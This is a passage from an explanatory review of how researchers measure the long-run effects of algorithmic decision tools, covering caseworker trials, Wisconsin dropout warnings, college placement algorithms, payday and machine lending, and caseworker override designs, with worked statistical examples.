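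The researchers had reasonable grounds for using the smaller sample, but they disclosed that it was not in their plan, so 21 per cent is the better figure to quote. They have also dropped 544 children who appeared in a still earlier analysis. An overflow team had handled those cases without consulting the tool, and including them had produced a misleading pattern in how investigations varied with the score.

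The number of investigations hardly changed, so any benefit must have come mainly from choosing different families. Among the children whom the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower where the team had seen the score, although this result is only weakly significant. Since the lottery made the groups with and without the tool equally at risk to begin with, this suggests that the tool helped teams recognise which children were safe to leave. When teams with the tool did investigate, they found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children, compared with 6 per cent without it.

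Oddly, the tool did not lead teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. When teams had the tool, their notes were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to distinguish new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which is consistent with this explanation. But seeing any number at all may have prompted the teams to think harder about the family, and the trial can't separate the two explanations. That would require a third group that saw random scores, which child protection agencies are unlikely to allow.

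The hospital records end in June 2022, so the researchers followed even the first children for only 20 months. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public list of trials, shows that they had planned to track hospital visits, truancy and test scores for up to 36 months, but they later found that they could not get the school records. Researchers could still link the children to later hospital, court or earnings records. But they would be comparing families who had the tool from the start with families who got it up to 17 months later, and a difference that small may have no measurable effect by adulthood.

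### When caseworkers have their own opinions

*Targeting labour market programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes an earlier Swiss trial that ended very differently from GeoMatch's. In this pilot, mentioned earlier, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. As in the Dane County bail trial, too few decisions changed to show whether following the advice would have helped.

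The contrast is probably partly due to what the officials knew. Swiss placement officers worked from files, never met the refugees and had no particular reason to prefer one canton over another. A caseworker talks to her client, forms a view of what he needs and has to defend the choice to him.

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a second trial in Swiss employment offices, which took place in the canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. After a first meeting, each caseworker recorded how long she expected the client to be out of work. For a random half of her clients, she then saw a model's prediction. The canton wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long unemployment and give them more help. The study covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers, each of whom had clients in both groups.

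The caseworkers reacted in the wrong direction, becoming more likely to arrange a second meeting within 30 days with clients predicted to find work quickly. Those clients then left unemployment sooner, and their later wages were no different. Clients predicted to stay unemployed for a long time got no extra attention.

An agency might suspect its staff of cream-skimming, which means concentrating on easy clients to improve their own results. Arni and Körtner could test this because they had the caseworkers' own forecasts. In the comparison group, caseworkers didn't hold more meetings with clients they expected to find work soon, so they had no general habit of favouring easy cases. Arni and Körtner's explanation is that caseworkers fear blame. If a client is still unemployed after a year, a caseworker can normally tell her supervisor that the case was difficult. She can't say that once a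 model has predicted 80 days, so she has a reason to make sure that this client in particular doesn't take longer. This is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because it didn't vary what supervisors could see.

The predictions were poor, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' guesses explained 3.3 per cent. The developers had only five months of data that included all the model's inputs, and many of the people in those data were still looking for work. Despite their inaccuracy, the predictions changed what caseworkers did and how soon some of their clients left unemployment.

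The results call for some caution. Of the four caseworker actions the researchers examined (holding meetings, assigning programmes, setting application targets and imposing sanctions), only meetings changed noticeably. That could be a chance result of running several tests, and splitting clients by predicted duration adds more tests. A plan written beforehand would have helped, but the AEA RCT Registry entry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), shows no sign of one. The entry dates from June 2026, twelve years after the experiment ended and seven years after the researchers finished collecting the data. It lists later earnings and job stability among the main outcomes, and the researchers have linked the jobseekers to social security records that cover both.

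## Score cutoffs and course placement in education

Many agencies turn a score into a decision with a fixed cutoff. Colleges, for example, let students above a certain mark into a course, and lenders refuse applicants below a certain credit score. People just above and just below the cutoff are usually very similar, but the agency treats them differently. Regression discontinuity compares these two groups, so researchers can use it even when an agency has used a tool for years without a lottery.

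### How the comparison works

Suppose a college uses a model to score each new student from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating, and offers tutoring to everyone who scores below 60. Comparing all tutored students with all other students would make tutoring look harmful, because the college tutors the students with the worst prospects. Researchers instead compare students who scored just below 60 with those who scored at or just above it. The graduation rates in the table are invented, and each score has the same number of students.

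| Score | Offered tutoring | Graduated |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | Yes | 63% |
| 58 | Yes | 64% |
| 62 | No | 62% |
| 64 | No | 64% |

The two groups' averages, 63.5 and 63 per cent, hardly differ, but the students with higher scores had better prospects to begin with. Researchers therefore draw a line through the results on each side of the cutoff and extend both lines to a score of 60. At that score, the line for tutored students is at 65 per cent and the line for the others is at 60 per cent. The gap of 5 percentage points is the estimated effect of the offer on a student who scores 60.

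With real data, researchers fit both lines at once. Let Y be the outcome, X the score and c the cutoff, and let D be 1 for people below the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The equation is

Y = α + τD + β(X − c) + γD(X − c) + error

and researchers fit it only to people whose scores are within a distance h of the cutoff. The effect is τ, the jump at the cutoff. In the example, α is 60, τ is 5, β is 1 and γ is −0.5, so the slope is 1 above the cutoff and 0.5 below it.

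The distance h is called the bandwidth, and in the example it is 4 points. A wider bandwidth includes more people, which reduces chance error. But if the true relationship is curved, a straight line fitted over a wide range can miss the curve at the cutoff and create a false jump. Researchers therefore try several bandwidths.

The comparison is fair only if nobody can choose which side of the cutoff a student lands on. A teacher who knows the cutoff might lower a student's marks slightly to get him tutoring. The students just below 60 would then include more of those with attentive teachers, who might have done better anyway. This usually leaves a pile-up of scores just below the cutoff. If 160 students score 58 or 59 and only 90 score 60 or 61, somebody has probably been adjusting the scores. Researchers also check that students on the two sides had similar attendance and family incomes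 beforehand. Nothing else should change at the cutoff. If the college also gives a grant to everyone below 60, the 5 points combine the effects of the grant and the tutoring.

Sometimes a cutoff only makes a service more likely. If 60 per cent of students just below the cutoff get tutoring, and 10 per cent of those just above it do, researchers can divide the 5 points by 0.5, the difference in tutoring rates, to get a complier effect of 10 points. This requires the same assumptions as in the job-centre trial.

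The estimate holds only near the cutoff. If the graduation rate without tutoring kept falling by one percentage point for each one-point drop in score, the offer would raise the rate by 7 percentage points among students who score 56. But the college offered tutoring to all of these students, so there is no comparison group to test this. The example provides no evidence about the offer's effect on students who score 20.

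### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched a system to predict whether each middle school student would graduate from high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, family income and facts about the school. High school counsellors mainly used the predictions made in eighth grade, the last year of middle school, to decide which new students to look at first.

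*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023; published as a conference paper in 2025) analysed nearly a decade of state records. The records included both an eighth-grade score and a graduation result for about 215,000 students in four year groups.

The department turned each score into a label using a threshold of 78.5 per cent and a margin of error, usually about 3 points. It labelled students "high risk" if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, "low risk" if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate risk" otherwise. This created two cutoffs, at scores of roughly 75.5 and 81.5. About 11 per cent of students got the high-risk label and 6 per cent the moderate one.

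The system was good at ranking students. About 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students. When one student graduated on time and another didn't, the first had the higher score about 80 per cent of the time. But the scores were too low, especially for white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would therefore have reached white students before non-white students at equal risk.

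To test whether the high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below the lower cutoff with students just above it. Scores did not bunch at the cutoff, and the two groups had similar attendance and backgrounds.

| Distance from the cutoff | Students | Effect of the high-risk label on graduating on time, in percentage points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 (−4.0 to 15.5) |
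| Up to 1 point (main estimate) | 1,888 | +4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |
| Up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 (−2.5 to 7.3) |

All three intervals include zero. Perdomo and colleagues consider the results largely insensitive to the bandwidth, though the estimate halves at the widest setting. The estimated effect of moving a student from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points and was also uncertain.

The label may still have helped students. With an interval as wide as the main one, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 10 points or more. Only about 17 per cent of moderate-risk students failed to graduate on time, so an effect that large would mean the label prevented more than half of those failures. Even an effect of 4.8 points would be impressive, as it is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. Five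 more year groups with eighth-grade scores have now reached their graduation date, and adding them would make the interval about a third narrower.

### Why good predictions brought little measurable gain

Students labelled high-risk did not necessarily get help. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools start with them, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn the predictions into effective support. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes the score as "a starting point for inquiry" and adds that schools could set their own thresholds. Counsellors could also see the score, and a sensible counsellor would treat a 75.4 and a 75.6 alike. If counsellors did this, the system might help many students without producing a jump in outcomes at the cutoff.

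The researchers also had no records of which students got extra help, so they couldn't calculate a complier effect. Their closest measure of exposure was a count of how often each district logged in. About two thirds of districts logged in each year, and the main estimate uses only districts that logged in every year from 2018 to 2021, the period the login data cover. But the students in the study had received their eighth-grade scores earlier, between 2013 and 2017. The department also replaced the preliminary scores it released each autumn with final ones, and kept only the final ones. It says that this changed few labels, but students near a cutoff were the most likely to be affected.

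Schools may also have already known where dropouts were concentrated. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other students. The on-time graduation rate among the lowest-ranked 11 per cent was 61 per cent for the full model and 68 per cent for the school-level model. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

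Perdomo and colleagues argue that targeting schools would therefore raise graduation just as much as targeting individuals. This depends on how the help works. Suppose a programme has 1,000 places. If it adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it produces 50 extra graduates under either method. But suppose it instead helps only students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, and one in eight of them then graduates. The full model finds 390 of these students and the school-level model 320, so the programme would produce about 49 extra graduates with the first and 40 with the second. However, the students picked by the school-level model had better marks and attendance, so they may have been easier to help. The Wisconsin data can't settle this. School-level targeting also overlooks struggling students in good schools, and Perdomo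 and colleagues warn that it may work less well in places less segregated than Wisconsin.

Trials of similar systems have not shown large benefits either. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

The state responded publicly to the charge of bias but said little about whether the labels worked. After the news site The Markup investigated the system, a DPI spokesperson declined to answer questions but sent a statement, quoted in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). She denied that the analysis was racist, calling it "math that reflects our systems", and argued that the department needed such tools because of racism in education. The department later said it was studying the system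 and considering changes, according to García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. Wisconsin DPI then told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system and withdrawing the scores from 12 October 2023 so that it could explore tools that would better meet schools' needs. It did not mention the research or the criticism in the letter.

### Placing college students by algorithm

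American community colleges accept almost anyone who has finished high school. Many then use a test to decide who must take remedial maths or English before starting college-level courses. Students pay tuition for remedial courses, but the credits don't count towards a degree.

Many regression discontinuity studies use the cutoffs on these tests, which can show whether students near the cutoff benefit from remedial courses. *How Can Placement Policy Improve Math Remediation Outcomes* (Ngo and Melguizo, 2016) found that remedial maths set these students back, and that switching to a computer-adaptive test made the setback worse. Researchers ran a randomised trial at seven community colleges in New York State to find out whether an algorithm would place students better than the test.

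Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, explain that the algorithms were simple regressions because the colleges' software couldn't run anything complicated. Each predicted a student's chance of getting at least a C in the first college-level course. It used high school grades, usually combined with placement test scores and facts such as years since high school. Test scores alone explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 per cent in maths. Adding high school grades typically explained another 10 per cent in each subject.

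Teachers at each college chose the cutoffs after seeing how many students each possible cutoff would place in college-level courses and how many of those would probably pass. They generally kept the expected pass rate the same, but could let more students into these courses because the algorithm predicted better than the test.

From 2016 to 2017, the colleges' systems randomly assigned each new student to placement by the test or by the algorithm. Neither students nor teachers knew which method had been used. The algorithm put 80 per cent of students in college-level English, compared with 46 per cent under the test. In maths, the shares were about 43 and 37 per cent.

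The trial also showed how much harm selective labels can do. Colleges normally know how students do in a college-level course only if their old test scores placed them there. At one college, 99 per cent of students qualified for college-level English under at least one of the two methods, so the lottery produced results for a random sample of almost every kind of student. Bergman and colleagues found that an English model trained only on students who passed the old test's cutoff had an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for a model without that restriction. Predicting a 50 per cent chance for everybody would have given 0.25. In maths, the restriction made almost no difference.

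### What lasted for four and a half years

In the first term, the algorithm raised the share of students who passed college-level English by 7 percentage points and the share who passed college-level maths by 1.9 points. Students also earned about half a credit more. Bergman and colleagues followed the earliest students for two and a half years and found that the gains in credits had persisted or grown slightly.

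The Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness, which ran the trial, later used the state university system's records to follow all 12,796 students for nine terms. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) reports that most of the overall gains had faded by then. Students placed by the algorithm were still about 2 percentage points more likely to have passed college-level English, but there was no clear difference in maths, total college credits or degrees. About 21 per cent of each group had earned a degree or certificate. The algorithm saved about 140 dollars per student overall because students took fewer remedial courses.

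These averages include many students whom both methods would have placed in the same course. The colleges had recorded both placements for every student, so Kopko and colleagues could also limit the comparison to students whom the two methods would have placed differently.

| Difference after nine terms | Moved up, English | Moved up, maths | Moved down, English | Moved down, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
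| Share of students placed by the algorithm | 44% | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Passed the college-level course | +7 points | +8 points | −7 points | −5 points |
| College credits earned in all subjects | +3 | +3 | −4 | No clear difference |

The table helps explain the small overall effects. In English, a gain of 7 points for 44 per cent of students and a loss of 7 points for 7 per cent average out to a gain of about 2.6 points. In maths, the same calculation gives less than 1 point.

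Students moved up in English were also 2.4 points more likely to have earned a degree or certificate or transferred to a four-year college. Kopko and colleagues treat this result with caution because they tested many outcomes. Their records also missed degrees from colleges outside the state system.

*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combines the New York trial with one in Minnesota and Wisconsin, covering 29,999 students in total. The second trial used simple rules instead of an algorithm. Students could qualify for a college-level course through their high school grades or another measure, and nobody was moved down. Across the two trials, students who were moved up were about 8 percentage points more likely to pass the college-level course within nine terms and earned nearly two more credits. The effect on degrees and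 transfers was 1.2 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.196).

The algorithm predicted better than the test. Students whom only the algorithm favoured passed at rates at least 10 points higher than students whom only the test favoured. Yet Litschwartz and colleagues found that when the algorithm moved students down to remedial English, the move made them 5.1 points less likely to earn a degree or certificate or transfer. If better predictions had caused the gains, these students should have benefited too. Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the gains came from letting more students skip remedial courses. A student with a low chance of passing a course can still do better by starting it straight away.

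In the combined trials, 62 per cent of students who took a maths test would have gone into remedial maths under either method. The lottery couldn't change their placement, so it provides no evidence on whether they needed the course. The trials therefore don't prove that colleges should abolish remedial courses.

The long follow-up also affects how fair the algorithm looks. At the college with nearly complete results, Black students scored at least 0.37 standard deviations lower on the maths test than white students who were equally likely to pass the course. With the algorithm, the gap was at most 0.07, so it was much fairer by that measure. But after nine terms, Kopko and colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm had narrowed the gaps between racial groups in who passed college-level maths or English.

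### Admissions and AI tutoring

Evidence on newer uses of AI in education covers much earlier outcomes, such as admission decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random for each application. The models put over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

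The study measures only the admission decision. Students admitted in 2022 could have graduated in 2026, so the university could now link the applicants to degree records, and in a few years to earnings. But the choice of score changed so few decisions that linking the records would show little about the effects of admission. The Dane County bail trial has the same problem.

The AI tutoring experiment with reading problems described earlier did not follow its participants into later courses or jobs. A school system that introduces an AI tutor could make such a follow-up possible by using a lottery to choose which classes get it first.

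## Lending: following refused applicants as well as borrowers

A lender can see whether its borrowers repay, but it usually learns nothing more about the people it refuses. This is known as the selective labels problem, and it affects most research on automated lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits an American online lender that approves and prices loans with no human involvement, and its main analysis covers 79,251 loans that the lender issued. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* tests machine-learning models against repayment on newly opened accounts. Such data can show whether a model predicts repayment accurately, but not how a refusal affected the applicant.

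Repayment is also a poor measure of whether a loan helped, because the lender counts a loan as a success even if the borrower repaid it on time by falling behind on rent.

### Records that cover both groups

Credit bureaus collect account records from many lenders, so a refused applicant's file keeps growing after the refusal. In Britain the file covers six years of loans, credit cards and overdrafts, with monthly balances and missed payments, but not rent or local taxes. Court records list bankruptcies, and tax records show earnings, whether or not the person got the loan.

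Researchers need to choose outcomes that both borrowers and refused applicants can have. Refused applicants can't miss payments on a loan they didn't get, so counting all missed payments would make almost any loan look harmful. Missed payments on other debts are a fairer measure.

### British payday loans

Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers are supposed to repay within weeks. In 2012 and 2013 the average British payday loan was £260 for 17 days, at an annual rate of around 500 per cent. Most lenders took applications online and decided on them automatically, refusing anyone whose credit score fell below a cutoff.

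*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, uses records that Britain's financial regulator obtained from lenders, covering about 99 per cent of the payday loans issued over two years. Eleven large lenders also supplied their refused applications, scores and cutoffs. A credit bureau matched applicants to their credit files by name, address and date of birth. The data cover 4.6 million people, and the study focuses on the roughly 1.5 million first-time applicants.

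Because the records covered almost the whole market, the researchers could tell when a refused applicant borrowed from another payday lender. About half of first-time applicants got no loan from their first application, and roughly a quarter of those applicants had a payday loan by the end of the period. A study of one lender would have wrongly counted these borrowers as having no loan.

Scoring just above a cutoff instead of just below it raised the chance of getting a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points. The table gives the effects of getting a loan for compliers, the applicants who would get one if they scored just above the cutoff but not if they scored just below it.

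| Outcome | Effect in the first six months, in percentage points | Effect in months six to twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment on another debt | −1 (not significant) | +31 |
| Other debt in default, as a share of all debt | −4 | +7 |
| Went over an overdraft limit | +12 | +13 |

Monthly estimates show that the loans helped borrowers slightly for the first two or three months, with less of their other debt in default and fewer breaches of overdraft limits. But over the first six months as a whole, borrowers were more likely to have exceeded an overdraft limit. The early fall in defaults also missed the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing 17 main outcomes. The loans later increased missed payments on other debts by about two thirds, a larger and much more certain effect.

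One reason may be that borrowers went on to borrow more. In the first six months they made 0.59 more applications for other kinds of credit, an increase of about half.

Gathergood and colleagues point out that getting money in an emergency can be worth a later default. A man who used the loan to repair the car he drives to work might have lost his job without it, and a credit file would not show that. Borrowers with scores well above the cutoffs also seemed to suffer less, although that comparison relies on statistical adjustment. Britain has capped the cost of these loans since 2015, so today's loans may do less damage.

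Studies of single lenders have found less harm. *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman, 2015) matched an American lender's applicants to credit bureau files and found that the loans had no significant effect on credit scores. *High-Cost Credit and Borrower Reputation* examines whether using an expensive lender makes it harder to borrow later, because other lenders can see the loan. According to Gathergood and colleagues, this line of research studied a British lender with about 2 per cent of the market and found that applicants' credit scores fell whether or not they got the loan. But the researchers could not see whether refused applicants had borrowed elsewhere, and such borrowing would hide some of the loan's effect.

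### Payday loans and bankruptcy in Texas

Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, followed 145,159 people who first applied to one payday lender in Texas between 2000 and 2004. They matched these applicants to the state's 556,767 personal bankruptcy petitions from 2000 to 2006, using names, postcodes and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The lender refused 99.6 per cent of first-time applicants below its cutoff and approved 96.9 per cent of those above it.

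Among the 31,892 applicants closest to the cutoff, scoring above it raised the share who filed for bankruptcy within a year by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 1.9 per cent. Over two years the increase was 3.0 points, from a base of 2.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6 points.

The raw gap is much smaller. After two years, 3.4 per cent of those above the cutoff had filed for bankruptcy, compared with 2.8 per cent of those below it. The larger estimate comes from fitting a flexible curve on each side, and such curves can bend sharply near a cutoff. When the researchers used standard methods to choose the range of scores to include, the two-year estimates fell to between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points, which are probably more reliable. The loans seem to have caused bankruptcies, but the evidence that they doubled the rate is weaker.

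The lender's own accounts would have shown little of this. At least half of the approved borrowers whose bankruptcy petitions the researchers examined owed the lender nothing when they filed, because they had repaid the debt or the lender had written it off. The average loan was only about 300 dollars, but approval led to about five more applications and 298 dollars in extra charges within a year. Skiba and Tobacman think these charges pushed some already struggling households into bankruptcy. They also note that bankruptcy can give people a fresh start, so a full evaluation would have to follow them afterwards.

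Some refused applicants borrowed elsewhere. Vanderbilt University's *Quick fix leads to personal bankruptcy* (2009), a summary of an early version of the study, reports that refusal doubled applicants' chance of taking out a pawn loan. The study therefore compares receiving a payday loan with whatever refused applicants did instead.

The lenders in both countries used conventional credit scores with fixed cutoffs. The results are therefore evidence about payday loans, not about machine learning.

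### Experiments on machine underwriting

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million loan applications to either an automated system or human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The applications led to about 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable than the human underwriters' loans, with a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower and interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. The published version adds that human underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complicated ones.

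The lottery made the two groups of applicants alike, but the system and the underwriters could then approve different people and offer them different terms. The lower default rate therefore doesn't show that any particular borrower was better off with the system. This hardly matters to the lender, but to measure the effect on applicants, researchers would have to look up everyone in the lottery, including those who never got a loan.

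If each application came from a different person, that study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of just 0.16 percentage points in an outcome that affects a fifth of people, with a million people in each group. Credit files could show whether refused applicants found another car loan and at what price, and tax records could show whether those without a car earned less.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. A model recommended credit limits to all of them, and a random half also got an on-screen slider for adjusting the limits. The firms with the slider later had customers who paid more promptly and had better credit scores. The improvement in credit risk was concentrated among private companies with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model had little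 information. Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was too short to show long-run effects. It also does not show what happened to a small business after a supplier cut its credit.

Newer studies mostly measure similar outcomes. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines how much loan officers add to the profits from an AI model's recommendations. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a delivery app in Mexico to predict default and profit. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice.

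### How a better default rate can hide harm

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 10,000 applicants to its old model and another 10,000 to a new one. The old model approves 6,000 people, of whom 480 default on the bank's loan, or 8 per cent. The new model is stricter and approves 5,000, of whom 300 default, or 6 per cent, so the bank considers it an improvement.

Three years later, researchers use credit files and court records to count everyone who is insolvent or in default on any debt. The figures are invented.

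| Applicants | Number in each group | In trouble, old model | In trouble, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Only the old model approves | 1,000 | 200 | 320 |
| Both models refuse | 4,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,100 | 2,220 |

Under the new model, nobody is better off and 120 more people are in trouble. The increase comes entirely from the 1,000 applicants whom only the old model would have approved. Many of them took out more expensive loans after the bank refused them, and the share in trouble rose from 20 to 32 per cent.

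Following refused applicants would not reveal this if researchers compared only those refused by the old model with those refused by the new one. The share in trouble falls from 35 per cent in the first group to 34.4 per cent in the second. Among approved applicants, it falls from 11.7 to 10 per cent. Both shares fall because the 1,000 people were riskier than the other approved applicants but are less risky than the other refused ones. Researchers would see the harm only by comparing all applicants, among whom the share in trouble rises from 21 per cent under the old model to 22.2 per cent under the new one.

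Refusal could also help applicants. If the bank's loans were as damaging as British payday loans, refusal might cut the share of the 1,000 in trouble from 20 to 10 per cent. The new model would then leave 100 fewer people in trouble, with the same default rate on the bank's loans.

Detecting the 1.2-point difference reliably would take about 18,500 applicants in each group. As in other comparisons of two models, the study could be much smaller if it included only the applicants on whom the models disagree. The effect on those people is 12 points, so a lottery with about 210 in each group would be enough. The bank would probably accept the lottery, since its old model would have approved all of them.

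### The closest evidence on machine learning

As of December 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to link lenders' machine-learning decisions to applicants' later earnings, housing or insolvency. The closest study is *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022), which followed both funded and refused applicants to Upstart, an American online lender whose model also considers education and work history. Carmichael worked for Upstart, which supplied the data, though according to the paper, the agreement with Upstart protected the researchers' independence.

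Applicants with low credit scores who got a loan were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to default on their credit cards than similar applicants who were refused (the average rate was 14 per cent). The borrowers' credit scores also rose within a year, and they were more likely to buy a first home. The payday studies found less encouraging results, perhaps because payday loans cost much more than Upstart's.

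To deal with hidden differences between the matched applicants, Di Maggio and colleagues also compared applicants on either side of two cutoffs. Upstart automatically refused anyone whose debt payments exceeded half their income or who had filed for bankruptcy in the previous 36 months. Applicants on the favourable side did better. But both cutoffs are fixed rules, separate from the machine-learning score, so the comparison can show whether a loan helped people near the limits but not whether the model chose the right people. Someone who knew about the bankruptcy rule could also wait until month 37 to apply, and people who plan that carefully might manage their debts better anyway.

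The model also rejected some applicants whom a traditional model would have accepted. They tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have been to college. They correspond to the 1,000 people in the example, and their later lives would be the most useful to study.

Simulations can't fill the gap. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) models the long-run effects of lending policies on 24,000 artificial people based on a public income dataset. It sets each person's chance of default, between 5 and 25 per cent, and their gain from repaying a loan. This is useful for working out what a policy would do under given assumptions, but it can't show whether a loan helps, because that is one of the assumptions.

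The records needed for a real study already exist in the United States. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They studied gaps in credit scores, not lenders' decisions. They found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people and 47 per cent of white people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years. An earlier analysis had missed such differences, mainly because it inferred race from postcodes. The census records include people's race, which auditors of lenders often have to estimate from names and addresses. If a lender supplied a list of all its applicants, with their scores and its decisions, researchers could use the same kind of linkage to find out what the refused applicants later earned.

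## When access was not randomised: caseworkers, rollout dates and matched groups

Most agencies introduce a tool without randomising access, and many let officials depart from its advice, so researchers cannot rely on a strict cutoff either. They then need some other reason why similar people got different treatment, such as which caseworker was free or when a county switched the tool on. Without one, they can compare treated people with similar untreated people, but they must assume that the registers record every difference that affects the outcome.

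### Caseworkers who override at different rates

Suppose a job centre's booking system gives each client whichever caseworker is free. One caseworker overrides the tool in 5 per cent of cases and another in 25 per cent. Over hundreds of appointments, the two caseworkers see much the same mix of people, so if the second caseworker's clients do worse, the overrides may be the reason. Economists call this a judge design, because many studies that use it compare strict and lenient judges.

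Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied it to 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish public employment service made in 2022. The service's tool used 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months. It then recommended either searching for work independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score, and overrode it in 13.5 per cent of cases.

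The design fails if some caseworkers get easier clients. Swedish jobseekers chose a time slot online without knowing whom they would meet, and all caseworkers rotated through all the slots. To check that caseworkers got similar clients, Rambjer calculated the override rate of each client's caseworker from that caseworker's other clients, then tested whether the client's age, education, country of birth and similar characteristics predicted it. Together, these characteristics did not significantly predict the override rate (p = 0.53), though they strongly predicted the tool's score.

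Caseworkers also have to differ consistently in how often they override recommendations. Here, clients whose caseworker had an override rate 10 percentage points higher were about 4 points more likely to have their own recommendation overridden.

The hardest assumption to defend is that caseworkers affect clients only through the decision being studied. If caseworkers who override often are also unusually encouraging, the comparison mixes the effect of overriding with the effect of encouragement. This is less of a concern in Sweden than elsewhere, because private firms did the coaching, a separate unit monitored job searches and clients had no regular caseworker. But caseworkers also influenced which programme a client joined. Those who were good at this might have overridden more often, though Rambjer found little sign that they did.

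Selective labels were still a problem, because nobody can observe whether a person sent on a course would have found work without it. Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed for bail decisions. An example with invented figures shows how it works for jobseekers with high scores, whom the tool would leave to search alone. Some caseworkers left 80 per cent of this group to search alone, and 62 per cent of those people found work. For caseworkers who left 90 per cent, the figure was 60 per cent. Extending the line to 100 per cent gives 58 per cent, an estimate of the share who would have found work if every caseworker had followed the tool for this group. The method works best when some caseworkers are already close to 100 per cent, and in Sweden the highest rate was 97 per cent.

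When the caseworkers and the tool left the same share of people to search alone, 1.3 percentage points fewer of those people found work under the caseworkers' choices. Compared with the tool, the caseworkers had therefore given more programme places to people with good prospects and fewer to those who most needed help. Only about 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the tool. The tool beat a random allocation by 1.8 points, so the caseworkers were about half a point better than random. One sentence in the paper puts them half a point worse, but this contradicts the paper's table and the arithmetic.

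The tool classified only 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. The service had trained it on its own register, and a manual check found that 20 to 25 per cent of case files mentioned a job or course of study missing from the register. Rambjer measured employment with monthly payroll tax records instead. The service also applied cutoffs that changed with how long a person had been unemployed, which made the ranking worse. Using the original scores would have beaten random allocation by 2.8 points.

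The people who most need a place may not be those who benefit most from it, so Rambjer also looked at employment among all clients. Overriding at the average rate, rather than never, lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. At twelve months the estimated loss was about 0.7 points, with an interval from a loss of about 2.1 to a gain of 0.7. Fewer than half of the cases had been followed that long.

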